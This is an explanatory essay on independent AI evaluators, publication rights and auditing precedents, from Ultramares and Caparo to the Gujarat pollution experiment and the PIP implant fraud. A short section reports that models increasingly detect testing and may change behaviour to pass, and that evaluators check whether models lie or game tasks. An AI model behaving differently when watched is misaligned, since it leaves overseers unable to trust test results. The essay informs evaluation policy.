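# Independent AI auditors and evaluators: their duties to the public, legal protection and the right to publish

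## What outside evaluators of AI do and whom they answer to

A third-party evaluator is a person or organisation outside an AI developer and its commercial partners that tests the developer's AI systems or checks its claims about them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes an estimate of a few dozen such organisations worldwide. In September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI systems behaved in ways their developers had not expected, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Their promises included working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) pointed out that the accord left open who would fund these evaluators, how much they would see and to whom they would report.

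### A test in four working days

SecureBio is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do in biology, particularly whether they could help someone misuse it. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shortly before the model's release that September. OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five business days, but it ended up with four. SecureBio also reduced the scope of its assessment. Under AEF-1, a standard on the minimum conditions for independent testing that SecureBio helped to write, an evaluator often needs at least 20 business days.

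SecureBio's reports on earlier OpenAI models show the kind of work that has to fit into such a window. Some evaluations are knowledge tests, such as SecureBio's own Virology Capabilities Test, in which the model answers questions about practical virology and the evaluators compare its score with those of human specialists. Others are longer tasks that the model does with tools, such as rebuilding a published biological AI program or designing a protein.

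Evaluators also need the right version of the model, because developers train their products to refuse dangerous questions and a raw score doesn't distinguish a refusal from a wrong answer. On two of SecureBio's tests, Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused between 35 and 90 per cent of the questions, yet did better than a newer model on the ones they answered. SecureBio therefore asks for copies without the safety filters. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, such a copy beat every model the group had tried on a task about DNA synthesis screening, the checks that gene-synthesis firms run on their orders. It found a way past certain screening systems, though the method would be inconvenient for a criminal to use.

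SecureBio's experience with Astra was not unusual. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said this was because the companies "have all the bargaining power". The public knows about the missing day only because SecureBio disclosed it.

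### Evaluations, audits, certificates and red teams

Evaluators measure several capabilities, including biology. The security company Irregular tested Astra's hacking ability and reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model had found a memory flaw in a widely used open-source database and built a working attack on it. Other evaluators study behaviour, such as whether a model lies, games its task or does things nobody assigned to it. Some try to get past a model's safeguards, while others examine the company itself, including its monitoring and how it decides that a product is safe enough.

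An evaluation tests what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. It produces a finding and may have no pass mark. An audit checks a company, system or claim against a stated standard and ends in a conclusion that others may rely on. In certification, the checking body also issues a certificate or mark that the seller can show to customers. In the United States, Underwriters Laboratories has long done this for consumer products, at the manufacturers' expense. Red-teaming is a method that can be used in any of these, in which testers act as attackers and look for failures that nobody listed in advance. In March 2026 the nonprofit METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities.

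Readers can easily take "independently evaluated" to mean "audited". In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) defined auditing as requiring deep access to non-public information and independent verification of the company's claims. They wrote that this did not yet exist for the leading developers at the end of 2025. They proposed four levels of assurance, with an auditor able to rule out material deception by the company only at the highest, and judged the top two not yet feasible. They placed the best existing work, such as METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, at the lowest level.

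Even a well-run evaluation supports only limited conclusions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under human control, told NPR that it is hard to learn anything that holds outside a test's specific settings. Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested and may change their behaviour to pass. A high score on a biology test also does not directly show how many people are at risk. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists a better understanding of how scores relate to risk among the group's aims for 2026. Mallen still thought the evidence from evaluations was worth having because, in his view, it shows fairly strongly that current systems are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal.

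### Three ways in

Most outsiders test AI systems uninvited, and they don't need the developer's agreement. Anyone with an account can question a public model, and anyone with enough computing power can run a model whose weights (the trained numbers that make it up) the developer has released for download. The evaluator or its donors pay for the work, and anyone may read the result. No contract gives the developer a say over publication, although the developer can still close accounts or invoke its terms of use.

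Testing without a company's invitation gives evaluators more freedom but less access. They cannot examine models before release, versions without filters, or systems that a company runs only internally. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations since March 2023. METR carried out three of them with no company involvement, all on Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. The other twelve were partnerships on models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

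In a partnership, the developer grants the evaluator access, which gives the developer influence over timing and scope. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, takes no money from others, and refuses any payment that depends on the result. METR accepts no payment for these evaluations, but the companies give it free use of their models. The developer normally reads the findings first. It may then mention them in its system card, the report that companies publish alongside a new model, and the evaluator may publish its own report.

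The contract determines who can stop that second report, and as Brundage and colleagues observed, regulators and the public usually don't get to see it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract whose wording could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. SecureBio lets developers point out business secrets in a draft but doesn't let them remove unfavourable results. METR sent companies a draft of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* a week ahead as a notice, without asking for approval. However, the companies could redact non-public information about themselves, and any of them could have pulled out partway for any reason. The meaning of "confidential" matters a lot in all these arrangements because, as a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters, what a company regards as crucial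 intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge the risk.

The law is the third way in for outside evaluators, but in autumn 2026 it was still a narrow one for the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission describes the code of practice under the EU's AI Act as a way for developers to show that they comply with the Act, including through external evaluations. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) states that the code requires an independent assessment in certain situations, whereas NPR reported that the Act only recommends one. Both can be right because the code is voluntary, and companies that don't sign it may show compliance by other means.

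When a statute requires an outside evaluation, the legislature decides what the evaluator may see, and the company being evaluated commonly pays, as it does for a financial audit. Whether to publish the results is a separate decision, so a legislature could make testing compulsory and still leave the public with very little to read. Brundage and colleagues, who want far more auditing than there is now, would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to a regulator, while everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version.

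### Who the evaluators are and what they live on

METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are the evaluators mentioned most often. CNBC described such evaluators as small groups that mostly operate as nonprofits. METR began as a project inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in December 2023. Donations provide most of its funding, but it refuses money from AI companies and gifts made by or at the direction of employees of the leading ones. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models. Apollo Research, best known for testing whether models deceive their developers, also promotes its own product, Watcher. Transluce, a San Francisco research lab, builds public tools for understanding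 AI systems.

Philanthropy funds much of this work. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, invited universities, nonprofits and companies to propose work on capability tests, and expected to make grants of between $0.2 million and $5 million each. Koivula and Tlaie called such funding unpredictable and too small to support the whole field, and warned that small organisations can easily become dependent on the companies they assess. They proposed a common fund to which developers would contribute and which would itself choose and pay the assessors. Some nonprofits also receive government money. SecureBio, for example, belongs to a consortium that won a three-year EU contract to monitor how AI might widen access to chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

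Commercial evaluators live on fees and other sales. Under an agreement between the data company Scale AI and the US government's AI safety institute, developers could have Scale test their models and then "choose whether to share the results" with the institute, according to Scale AI's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI*. In September 2026, Anthropic picked the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with access to non-public material. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to other firms. If a third party must be strictly "outside the developer and its commercial partners", Accenture may not qualify.

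Taxpayers fund the government institutes. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the safety institute that worked with Scale. Since November 2024, ten governments and blocs, from Kenya to the European Union, have belonged to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which compares methods. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls third-party evaluators "crucial to supporting trusted adoption". The British and American institutes have tested models before release, but with the developers' cooperation, so their access has so far been closer to that of an invited guest than an inspector. Academics work mainly on university salaries and research grants, and usually have the same access as ordinary customers.

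Evaluators' ties to AI companies are not only financial. NPR quoted a METR disclosure that its need for access to unreleased models, and its free use of commercial ones, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR added that it shares a building with some AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with others. A field this small probably can't avoid such ties altogether. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, pointed out that anyone with the necessary expertise has probably crossed paths with the people under examination. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some evaluators have also faced political attacks for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and calculation how to do the most good.

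### The client and the public

Invited evaluators usually sign a non-disclosure agreement, a contract in which they promise not to reveal confidential information they receive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. This secrecy can keep outsiders from learning that a test is under way and asking about its results.

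Some of this secrecy protects people other than the developer. Irregular left out the technical details of Astra's attacks because systems in use might still have the flaws those attacks exploited, and SecureBio holds back material that could help someone make a weapon. No serious evaluator proposes to publish everything, and the disagreement is over who decides what to withhold.

A duty to a client comes from an agreement, and the client can enforce it or waive it. When a bank hires a security firm to break into its computers, the firm owes its report to the bank, and few people would object if the bank kept the report private. A duty to the public is owed to people outside the agreement, and the client cannot waive it. The financial auditor is the standard example of someone with such a duty. An AI evaluator under contract has a duty to its client and, at most, a self-imposed duty to the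 public. METR says its mission is to "discover and publish evidence" about advanced AI, and SecureBio publishes its own reports "where public disclosure is appropriate". If these commitments conflict with a contract, only the contract can be enforced in court.

Developers describe evaluators as working on the public's behalf. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it shows the material to outsiders and has them share their evidence and conclusions. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, is more guarded, stating that outside assessments may help to confirm safety claims or build confidence in them "in appropriate contexts".

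The public can benefit from tests it never hears about, as in the cases Brundage and colleagues cite, where the British and American institutes found safety problems and developers addressed them before release. But outsiders cannot tell whether a developer acted on the findings or released the model without doing so, and the companies' own reports leave out much of what they would need to know. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared several of these reports with a checklist of what readers need to interpret a biology or chemistry test. OpenAI's report on its o3 model met, at least in part, 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. In Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, no test met more than 5 of 19.

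AI companies now promise evaluators much deeper access, which will improve what the evaluators know. But the public may gain little if the company being tested still decides which findings are published.

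## Auditors' duties to the public before AI

For more than a century, companies have paid accountants to check their books, and banks and investors outside the arrangement have relied on the results. When an audit turned out to be wrong, some of these outsiders sued the accountants, but they usually lost. Legislatures seldom gave outsiders a right to compensation, but they did more for them than the courts by requiring auditors to publish their conclusions, report certain discoveries to regulators and maintain some independence from their clients.

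### A balance sheet in 32 copies

In January 1924 a New York rubber importer, Fred Stern & Co., hired the accountants Touche, Niven & Co. to certify its balance sheet. Stern depended on loans, and the accountants supplied 32 numbered copies of the certificate, knowing that Stern would show it to lenders. They certified that the company was worth about $1.07 million when it was insolvent. A Stern employee had added more than $700,000 of invented sales to the ledger. The junior accountant on the job included the figure in the company's assets, planning to leave the checking until later, but it seems that nobody ever checked it.

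Ultramares, a firm that financed other companies' trade, refused to lend to Stern without a certified balance sheet. Stern gave it one of the 32 copies, Ultramares made a series of loans, and in January 1925 Stern went bankrupt. Ultramares sued the accountants for negligence and later added a claim of fraud. A jury awarded the firm $187,576 for negligence, but the trial judge set the verdict aside. An appeal court restored it, and the case went to New York's highest court.

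In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo accepted that a jury could find the audit careless, but held that the accountants owed a duty of care only to their client, Stern, and a duty of honesty to lenders and investors. He reasoned that if a slip could make accountants liable to anyone who happened to see the balance sheet, they would face "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

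Cardozo had to explain why his court had earlier made public weighers pay for a mistake about a shipment of beans. In that case, the seller had ordered the certificate of weight so that one particular buyer could rely on it, and the weighers had given that buyer a copy. By contrast, nobody had mentioned Ultramares to the auditors at Touche, Niven. Cardozo thought that an audit mainly served the client and benefited others only incidentally.

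Cardozo also saw that a duty to outsiders would change how auditors had to behave. An accountant might reasonably accept a plausible explanation from an employer who is presumably honest. The same explanation might look inadequate if the accountant had an "independent duty to be suspicious even of one's principal". Cardozo argued against liability partly because accountants would have to meet both standards at once. But that suspicion is roughly what outsiders want from an auditor.

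Cardozo still ordered a new trial of the fraud claim, because the accountants had stated as a fact that the balance sheet agreed with the books, and a jury might conclude that they had never checked. He wrote that a sufficiently careless audit could be evidence of fraud, but that any wider duty "must be wrought by legislation".

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy newly issued shares can sue accountants who certified false figures in the offering document, and the accountants have to prove that they investigated properly. State courts disagreed about who could sue over ordinary annual audits. In 1983 New Jersey's highest court extended the auditor's duty to people whose reliance on the accounts was reasonably foreseeable, but the state's legislature narrowed the duty in 1995.

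### The bidder who paid too much

The English courts reached a similar position in 1990, in a case about the takeover of Fidelity, a maker of electrical equipment. Fidelity announced disappointing profits in May 1984, and its shares fell from 143p in March to 63p by June. Caparo Industries began buying them, bought more after the audited accounts went out to shareholders on 12 June, and owned 91.8 per cent of the company by October. Caparo then sued two directors for fraud and the auditors, Touche Ross, for negligence, alleging that the accounts showed a profit of about £1.3 million when Fidelity had really lost more than £400,000. The courts assumed that the allegations were true and considered only whether the auditors owed Caparo any duty.

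The Court of Appeal held that the auditors owed Caparo a duty of care because it was already a shareholder when it bought most of its shares. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, disagreed in *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990). Lord Bridge, who gave the leading speech, set out three conditions for a duty of care. The harm must be foreseeable, the parties must have a sufficiently close relationship, and it must be fair, just and reasonable to impose the duty. He admitted that the last two were little more than convenient labels, so he looked at what earlier cases about careless statements had in common. In all of them, the person giving the information knew that it would reach a particular person or identifiable group in connection with a particular kind of transaction, and that the recipient would very probably rely on it.

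An investor reading a public company's accounts does not fit that description. Lord Bridge based his reasoning on why Parliament had made audits compulsory. Shareholders own a company but leave directors to run it, so they need an independent report to decide, at the general meeting, whether the directors are running the company properly. If a careless audit damages that shared interest, the company itself can sue the auditor. A shareholder who uses the accounts to buy more shares is in the same position as any other member of the public, and the auditor owes that person no duty of care.

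Caparo's lawyers argued that claims would not be unlimited, because few people could sue over any one set of accounts and each could claim only the amount by which the shares fell when the truth came out. They added that without a duty to bidders, over-optimistic accounts would normally cost the auditor nothing. This argument is hard to dismiss, since the company itself may lose no money when its accounts are too optimistic. Even a high likelihood of a takeover did not persuade Lord Bridge that auditors owed bidders a duty, and like Cardozo he thought that a duty to everyone who might rely on the accounts was for the legislature to create.

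Both cases concerned financial loss, which Lord Bridge stressed the law treats differently from injury to people or damage to property. Later English cases about safety checks have reached different results. In 1995 the House of Lords decided that a ship classification society owed no duty to the owners of cargo that was lost when a damaged ship sank after the society's surveyor had let it sail. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly did owe a duty to a passenger injured when it crashed. The aircraft case is probably the closer precedent for someone who tests an AI system for dangerous capabilities, although the chain of events from a test result to an injury would usually be much longer.

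### The "public watchdog"

The best-known description of an auditor's duty to the public comes from an American tax dispute. In 1975 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) was checking the taxes of Amerada Hess, an oil company, when it found $7,830 of questionable payments. It opened a criminal investigation and demanded the files of the company's auditor, Arthur Young & Co. These included the auditors' estimates of how much more tax Amerada might have to pay if the IRS challenged its doubtful claims. Amerada told Arthur Young not to comply. A federal appeals court protected the papers because it feared that companies would otherwise stop being frank with their auditors and investors would suffer.

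In *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously decided that the IRS could obtain an auditor's working papers. Lawyers can often keep theirs from an opponent because their job is to present the client's case in the best possible light. Chief Justice Burger wrote that an auditor who certifies public accounts, by contrast, takes on "a public responsibility transcending any employment relationship with the client". He called this a "public watchdog" function and held that the auditor owed "ultimate allegiance" to the company's creditors and shareholders and to the investing public.

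The Court also addressed the worry that management would be less frank with auditors. An auditor cannot simply accept management's word about the company's taxes. If management withholds information, the auditor must give a qualified or adverse opinion, or decline to give one, which alerts investors that something may be wrong. The Court thought that no responsible management would run that risk to protect a doubtful tax position. This reasoning depends on the auditor being able to publish an unfavourable conclusion, and on the company not easily doing without an audit opinion. METR can say publicly that a developer restricted its access, if its agreement allows it to, but a developer can release a model without any opinion from METR.

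The decision containing the watchdog passage gave the tax authorities access to an auditor's papers. It did not make the papers public or help anyone to sue, though people sometimes quote the passage as though it made auditors answerable to investors in court. Eight years earlier, in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder*, the same court had held that investors suing under the main American rule against securities fraud must prove an intent to deceive. The defendants in that case were also auditors, and the investors had accused them only of negligence.

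### What auditors must publish and report

Giving an audit opinion is the auditor's most visible public duty. Under the British law that applied in *Caparo*, every shareholder received a copy of the auditor's report, and the company had to have it read out at the general meeting. Publicly traded American companies must file audited accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, and anyone can read them. The opinion is short and mostly standard wording. Since 2019, auditors of large American companies have also had to describe the matters that required their most difficult judgements, but the evidence behind the opinion stays in their files.

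Companies seldom publish accounts with an adverse audit opinion, because the SEC generally refuses to accept them, so a company that learns its auditor intends to write one has a strong reason to correct the figures first. Much of the public benefit of auditing therefore comes from corrections that readers of the accounts never hear about. Brundage and colleagues similarly credited unpublished tests with safety fixes, but investors know that a financial audit took place and what the auditor concluded.

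Auditors who come across something illegal have a further duty under section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act. Congress added the section in 1995, in the same law that made it harder for investors to bring securities-fraud suits. The U.S. Code sets out the procedure:

1. The auditor works out whether an illegal act is likely to have happened and how it would affect the accounts. It then informs management and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly trivial.
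2. The auditor reports to the full board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, the company has not taken proper action, and the failure is serious enough to justify an unusual audit report or a resignation.
3. The company has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
4. If the copy doesn't arrive, the auditor must resign or send its own report to the SEC within one more business day. An auditor who resigns must send the report anyway.

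Nobody can bring a private lawsuit against an auditor over what it writes in a report to the SEC under this procedure, and the SEC can fine an auditor that deliberately fails to send one. An auditor cannot avoid the duty to report by resigning.

However, these reports do not reach the public. The SEC's *PRA10A-1 Supporting Statement 2025* (2025) explains that they differ from most of the agency's filings, whose main purpose is to inform the markets. It says the procedure gives auditors "additional leverage" to make management correct illegal acts and adjust its published accounts.

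The reports are also rare. In GAO's *Review of Reporting Under Section 10A* (2000), Congress's audit office counted six up to mid-December 1999, although the duty had applied to financial years beginning in 1996 or later. The office returned to the subject in GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), and the blogger Francine (2012) put the total by 15 May 2003 at 29. Numbers stayed low long afterwards. American agencies need special approval to collect information from ten or more people a year. According to the SEC's *Federal Register 30-Day Notice*, the agency let its approval for these reports expire in June 2021 because it considered it unnecessary, but later asked for it back in case ten or more reports arrived in one year.

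The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, attributed the low numbers to companies fixing problems as soon as auditors raised them. That is plausible, and it is how the law is meant to work, but the numbers would also be low if auditors missed illegal acts or preferred not to call them illegal. By 1999 the SEC had identified seven more cases in which an auditor might have been required to report to it. On closer examination, it found no sign of illegal acts that required a report in four of them, and the other three became enforcement cases. Outsiders can't tell how often each explanation applies because they see neither the reports nor the problems that companies settled internally.

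The law requires more public disclosure when an auditor leaves. A listed American company that changes its auditor must report the change within four business days on Form 8-K, which companies use for important news between their regular reports. It must state whether the auditor resigned or the company dismissed it, whether either of the last two audit reports contained a qualification, and whether the two had serious disagreements in the previous two years about accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit. The former auditor then writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's statements, and the company must file that letter publicly.

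The notice doesn't always explain much, since companies often give no reason for the change and need to report only disagreements that would have affected the audit report if left unresolved. Still, investors learn that the auditor has gone, and a false explanation is risky when the auditor has a right of reply. Without such a rule, AI developers can withdraw from an evaluation without the public hearing of it.

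### After Enron

In November 2001 the Texas energy company Enron announced that investors should no longer rely on its accounts for the years since 1997, which its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. Enron filed for bankruptcy in December. In 2000 it had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, and many people suspected that Andersen had been reluctant to upset a client that paid it so much.

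Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, whose independence rules are now part of section 10A. While auditing a company, a firm may not do its bookkeeping, design its financial computer systems, value its assets, run its internal audit or supply several other services. The partner who leads the audit must be replaced after five years, though the firm can stay. A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on that company's audit as the firm's employee during the previous year. The company's audit committee appoints, pays and supervises the auditor, and its members may take no fees from the company apart from their pay as directors. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline audit firms.

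Accenture's commercial ties to Anthropic would probably disqualify it as Anthropic's independent auditor under American rules, because the SEC forbids most business relationships between auditors and their clients. These rules don't remove the main conflict of interest, because the audited company still pays the auditor and its own board committee chooses them.

The rules also depend on a regulator with political support. CPA Practice Advisor's *Audit Firms Aren't Feeling the Heat From PCAOB, SEC Enforcers* reported that the PCAOB survived an attempt to abolish it in 2025 only because a Senate budget rule blocked the proposal. Its chair resigned at the SEC chair's request, and it postponed a new standard on audit firms' quality control by a year, to 15 December 2026. Brattle's consultancy report *2025 Enforcement Activity Involving Auditors* (2026) forecast that the number of PCAOB enforcement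 actions would fall substantially and that penalties would fall even more.

### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat requires factories that could cause serious pollution to commission a yearly audit from a private firm and submit it to the state's pollution regulator. The factories chose and paid their auditors, much as companies choose and pay accountants. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to change this for some factories, and described the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

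In their two-year experiment, the researchers randomly put 233 of 473 plants under new rules and left the rest under the old system. They assigned auditors to the 233 plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated some of the auditors' measurements at a random selection of plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks.

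Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust from factory chimneys, but the back-checks showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come simply from honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

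Average emissions at plants under the new rules then fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. The average effect was modest, but the regulator had not changed the limits or the penalties. The most likely reason for the cuts is that plants expected the regulator to learn how much they really polluted, and it tended to save its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

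The experiment cannot show which of the changes produced the results. Random assignment, central payment and back-checks began together, and the same group also received a bonus for accuracy in the second year. Back-checks might have been enough even if the factories had kept paying the auditors, and central payment might have achieved little without them. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment when it revised its audit system in 2015.

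The experiment also did not test the effect of publication. The reports went to the regulator, and the researchers did not compare plants whose results were published with plants whose results were not. It is therefore good evidence that an auditor's reports can serve the public without being published, provided that a regulator reads them and can punish violations. Applying this finding to AI takes some care, because a second team of engineers can measure the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit, whereas two AI evaluators may reasonably disagree about what to measure, and most dangerous capabilities have no legal limit.

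### Drug trials and the right to publish

Medical researchers have more experience with disputes over publication itself. Drug companies pay universities and hospitals to test their products, and the investigators expect to report the results in journals. Two disputes in the 1990s showed how much publication could depend on a clause in the contract.

The first began in 1987, when the maker of Synthroid, the leading brand of a thyroid hormone, hired Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco, to compare it with cheaper versions. Dong's team found all four products in the study worked equally well. Boots Pharmaceuticals, which then owned Synthroid, spent years attacking the research. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* accepted the paper for publication in January 1995, but the contract barred publication without the company's written consent. Boots threatened to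 sue, the university would not defend the researchers, and Dong withdrew the paper shortly before publication. Meanwhile, a company scientist and colleagues published their own analysis of the data, which reached the opposite conclusion.

*Bioequivalence of Generic and Brand-name Levothyroxine Products in the Treatment of Hypothyroidism*, by Dong, Hauck and colleagues, finally came out in April 1997. By then the *Wall Street Journal* had reported the story and American drug regulators had pressed the brand's new owner. The researchers had estimated that switching to the cheaper versions could save American patients $356 million a year.

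The second dispute concerned patients' safety. Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, was testing deferiprone, a drug that removes the excess iron caused by regular blood transfusions. The manufacturer, Apotex, helped fund the trials. In 1996 she concluded that the drug was losing its effect in some patients, and the hospital's ethics board told her to inform the participants. Apotex ended the trials and threatened legal action if she disclosed the risk. One of her contracts gave the company control over disclosure until a year after the trial. She told the patients anyway, later also reported possible liver damage, and published her findings in 1998.

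Thompson, Baird and Downie (2001) investigated the affair for the Canadian Association of University Teachers and concluded that the hospital and the university had failed to give Olivieri effective support. Other researchers disputed the liver findings, and regulators approved the drug in Europe in 1999 and in the United States in 2011. The case for letting her publish therefore has to hold even if she was wrong. She was a qualified investigator who had seen what she took to be a danger, and publication let patients take it into account and other scientists test it.

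In September 2001 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*, responded with a joint editorial, *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability*. The committee told researchers not to sign agreements that interfered with their access to the data or their freedom to publish, and said its members' journals would refuse studies whose terms gave the sponsor sole control of the data or let it withhold publication. This threat had some force because drug companies want good results to appear in leading journals. It did little for studies that sponsors had already suppressed, since no journal would receive them.

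The new rule had little effect on contracts at first. Within months, Schulman, Seils and colleagues (2002) surveyed 108 American medical schools for *A National Survey of Provisions in Clinical-Trial Agreements between Medical Schools and Industry Sponsors*. At the median school, only 1 per cent of agreements for multi-site trials guaranteed authors access to all the data.

Attitudes were better three years later. In *Academic Medical Centers' Standards for Clinical-Trial Agreements with Industry*, Mello, Clarridge and Studdert (2005) found that more than 85 per cent of research administrators would reject a clause letting the sponsor decide whether to publish, but half would let the sponsor draft the article. The administrators were reporting what they would accept, and the researchers did not check their answers against signed contracts.

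*Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2006) examined the protocols, or detailed plans, of 44 company-initiated trials that a Danish ethics committee had approved in 1994 and 1995. Forty of the protocols limited the investigators' right to publish. In half of the trials, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the published articles mentioned these limits. Protocols from 2004, after the editors' rule, contained similar limits.

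*Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examined 647 company-sponsored trial protocols from Switzerland, Germany and Canada. About 70 per cent mentioned an agreement on publication, and most of those gave the company a right to review manuscripts or to reject them. Ethics committees had approved the trials between 2000 and 2003, so some began before the editors' rule. The figures also combine the two rights, although a right to review threatens the public much less than a veto.

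The editors had more success with a rule they could check. In 2004 they announced that they would publish only trials that had been publicly registered before enrolling patients. Editors can easily look up a registration number, but they rarely see the contract between a company and a hospital. Registrations on the US government's site, ClinicalTrials.gov, rose from about 13,000 to nearly 23,000 in the few months around the 2005 deadline. Anyone could now see that a registered trial existed, even if its results were never published.

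A 2007 law went further and required the sponsors of many American trials to post their results on the same site, normally within a year of completion. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers 4,209 trials whose results were due. About 41 per cent had reported on time, and 64 per cent had reported at all. Companies did considerably better than universities and hospitals. When the study appeared, the government had not fined anyone for missing the deadline.

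## European notified bodies, from 1985 to the AI Act

Makers of certain products, from lifts to heart valves, may not sell them in the European Union until an outside private organisation, called a notified body, has examined the product or the factory and issued a certificate. The EU's AI Act extends this arrangement to some AI systems.

### One certificate for the whole market

The European Community at first tried to remove trade barriers by agreeing detailed technical rules for each kind of product. Governments had to agree unanimously, and a single directive could take many years. In May 1985 the member states adopted the New Approach, which left most of the technical detail to standards bodies. The system has grown since then, but legislation still comes first and detailed standards follow.

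Legislators set essential requirements in general terms. A medical device, for example, must not endanger patients when doctors use it as intended. European standards organisations, whose committees rely heavily on industry experts, then write harmonised standards that turn the requirements into measurements and test methods. If a maker follows the relevant standard, the law presumes that its product complies. A maker may instead prove compliance some other way.

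For most products, the maker checks its own work, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. Riskier products need approval from a notified body. Each member state examines the organisations that apply, designates the competent ones and notifies the Commission and the other states, hence the name. Many notified bodies are commercial testing companies. The maker chooses one, in any member state, and pays its fee. With a certificate, the maker can sell throughout the EU, and no country may demand a second approval. National market surveillance authorities can still test goods on sale and order unsafe ones off the market.

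A notified body therefore has far more power over its client than an AI evaluator does, but it has a commercial reason to be lenient. A body that fails too many products may lose business to a competitor, and a certificate from the least demanding body in Europe gives access to the same market as one from the strictest.

The public has more access to the EU's product rules than to notified bodies' assessments of whether products meet them. In March 2024 the EU Court of Justice ruled for Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that publishes legal texts, and held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The ruling did not cover notified bodies' assessment reports.

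### The implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which made silicone breast implants in the south of France, hired the German testing company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body in 1997. *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, gives the dates. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, a notified body also had to examine their design. PIP submitted its design file on 25 February 2004 and received the certificate 19 days later.

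The approved design used a medical gel from the supplier NuSil, but from October 2002 PIP filled many of its implants with a cheap industrial silicone. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008 and announced all of them in advance. According to *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020), a ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof), PIP switched production back to the approved gel before each visit and hid all traces of the industrial silicone.

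PIP also deleted its purchases of industrial gel from its computer records, but it kept the records of its NuSil purchases, and those were enough to expose the fraud. In 2004 the company bought no approved gel, yet it made about 20,000 implants, as many as in the previous three years combined.

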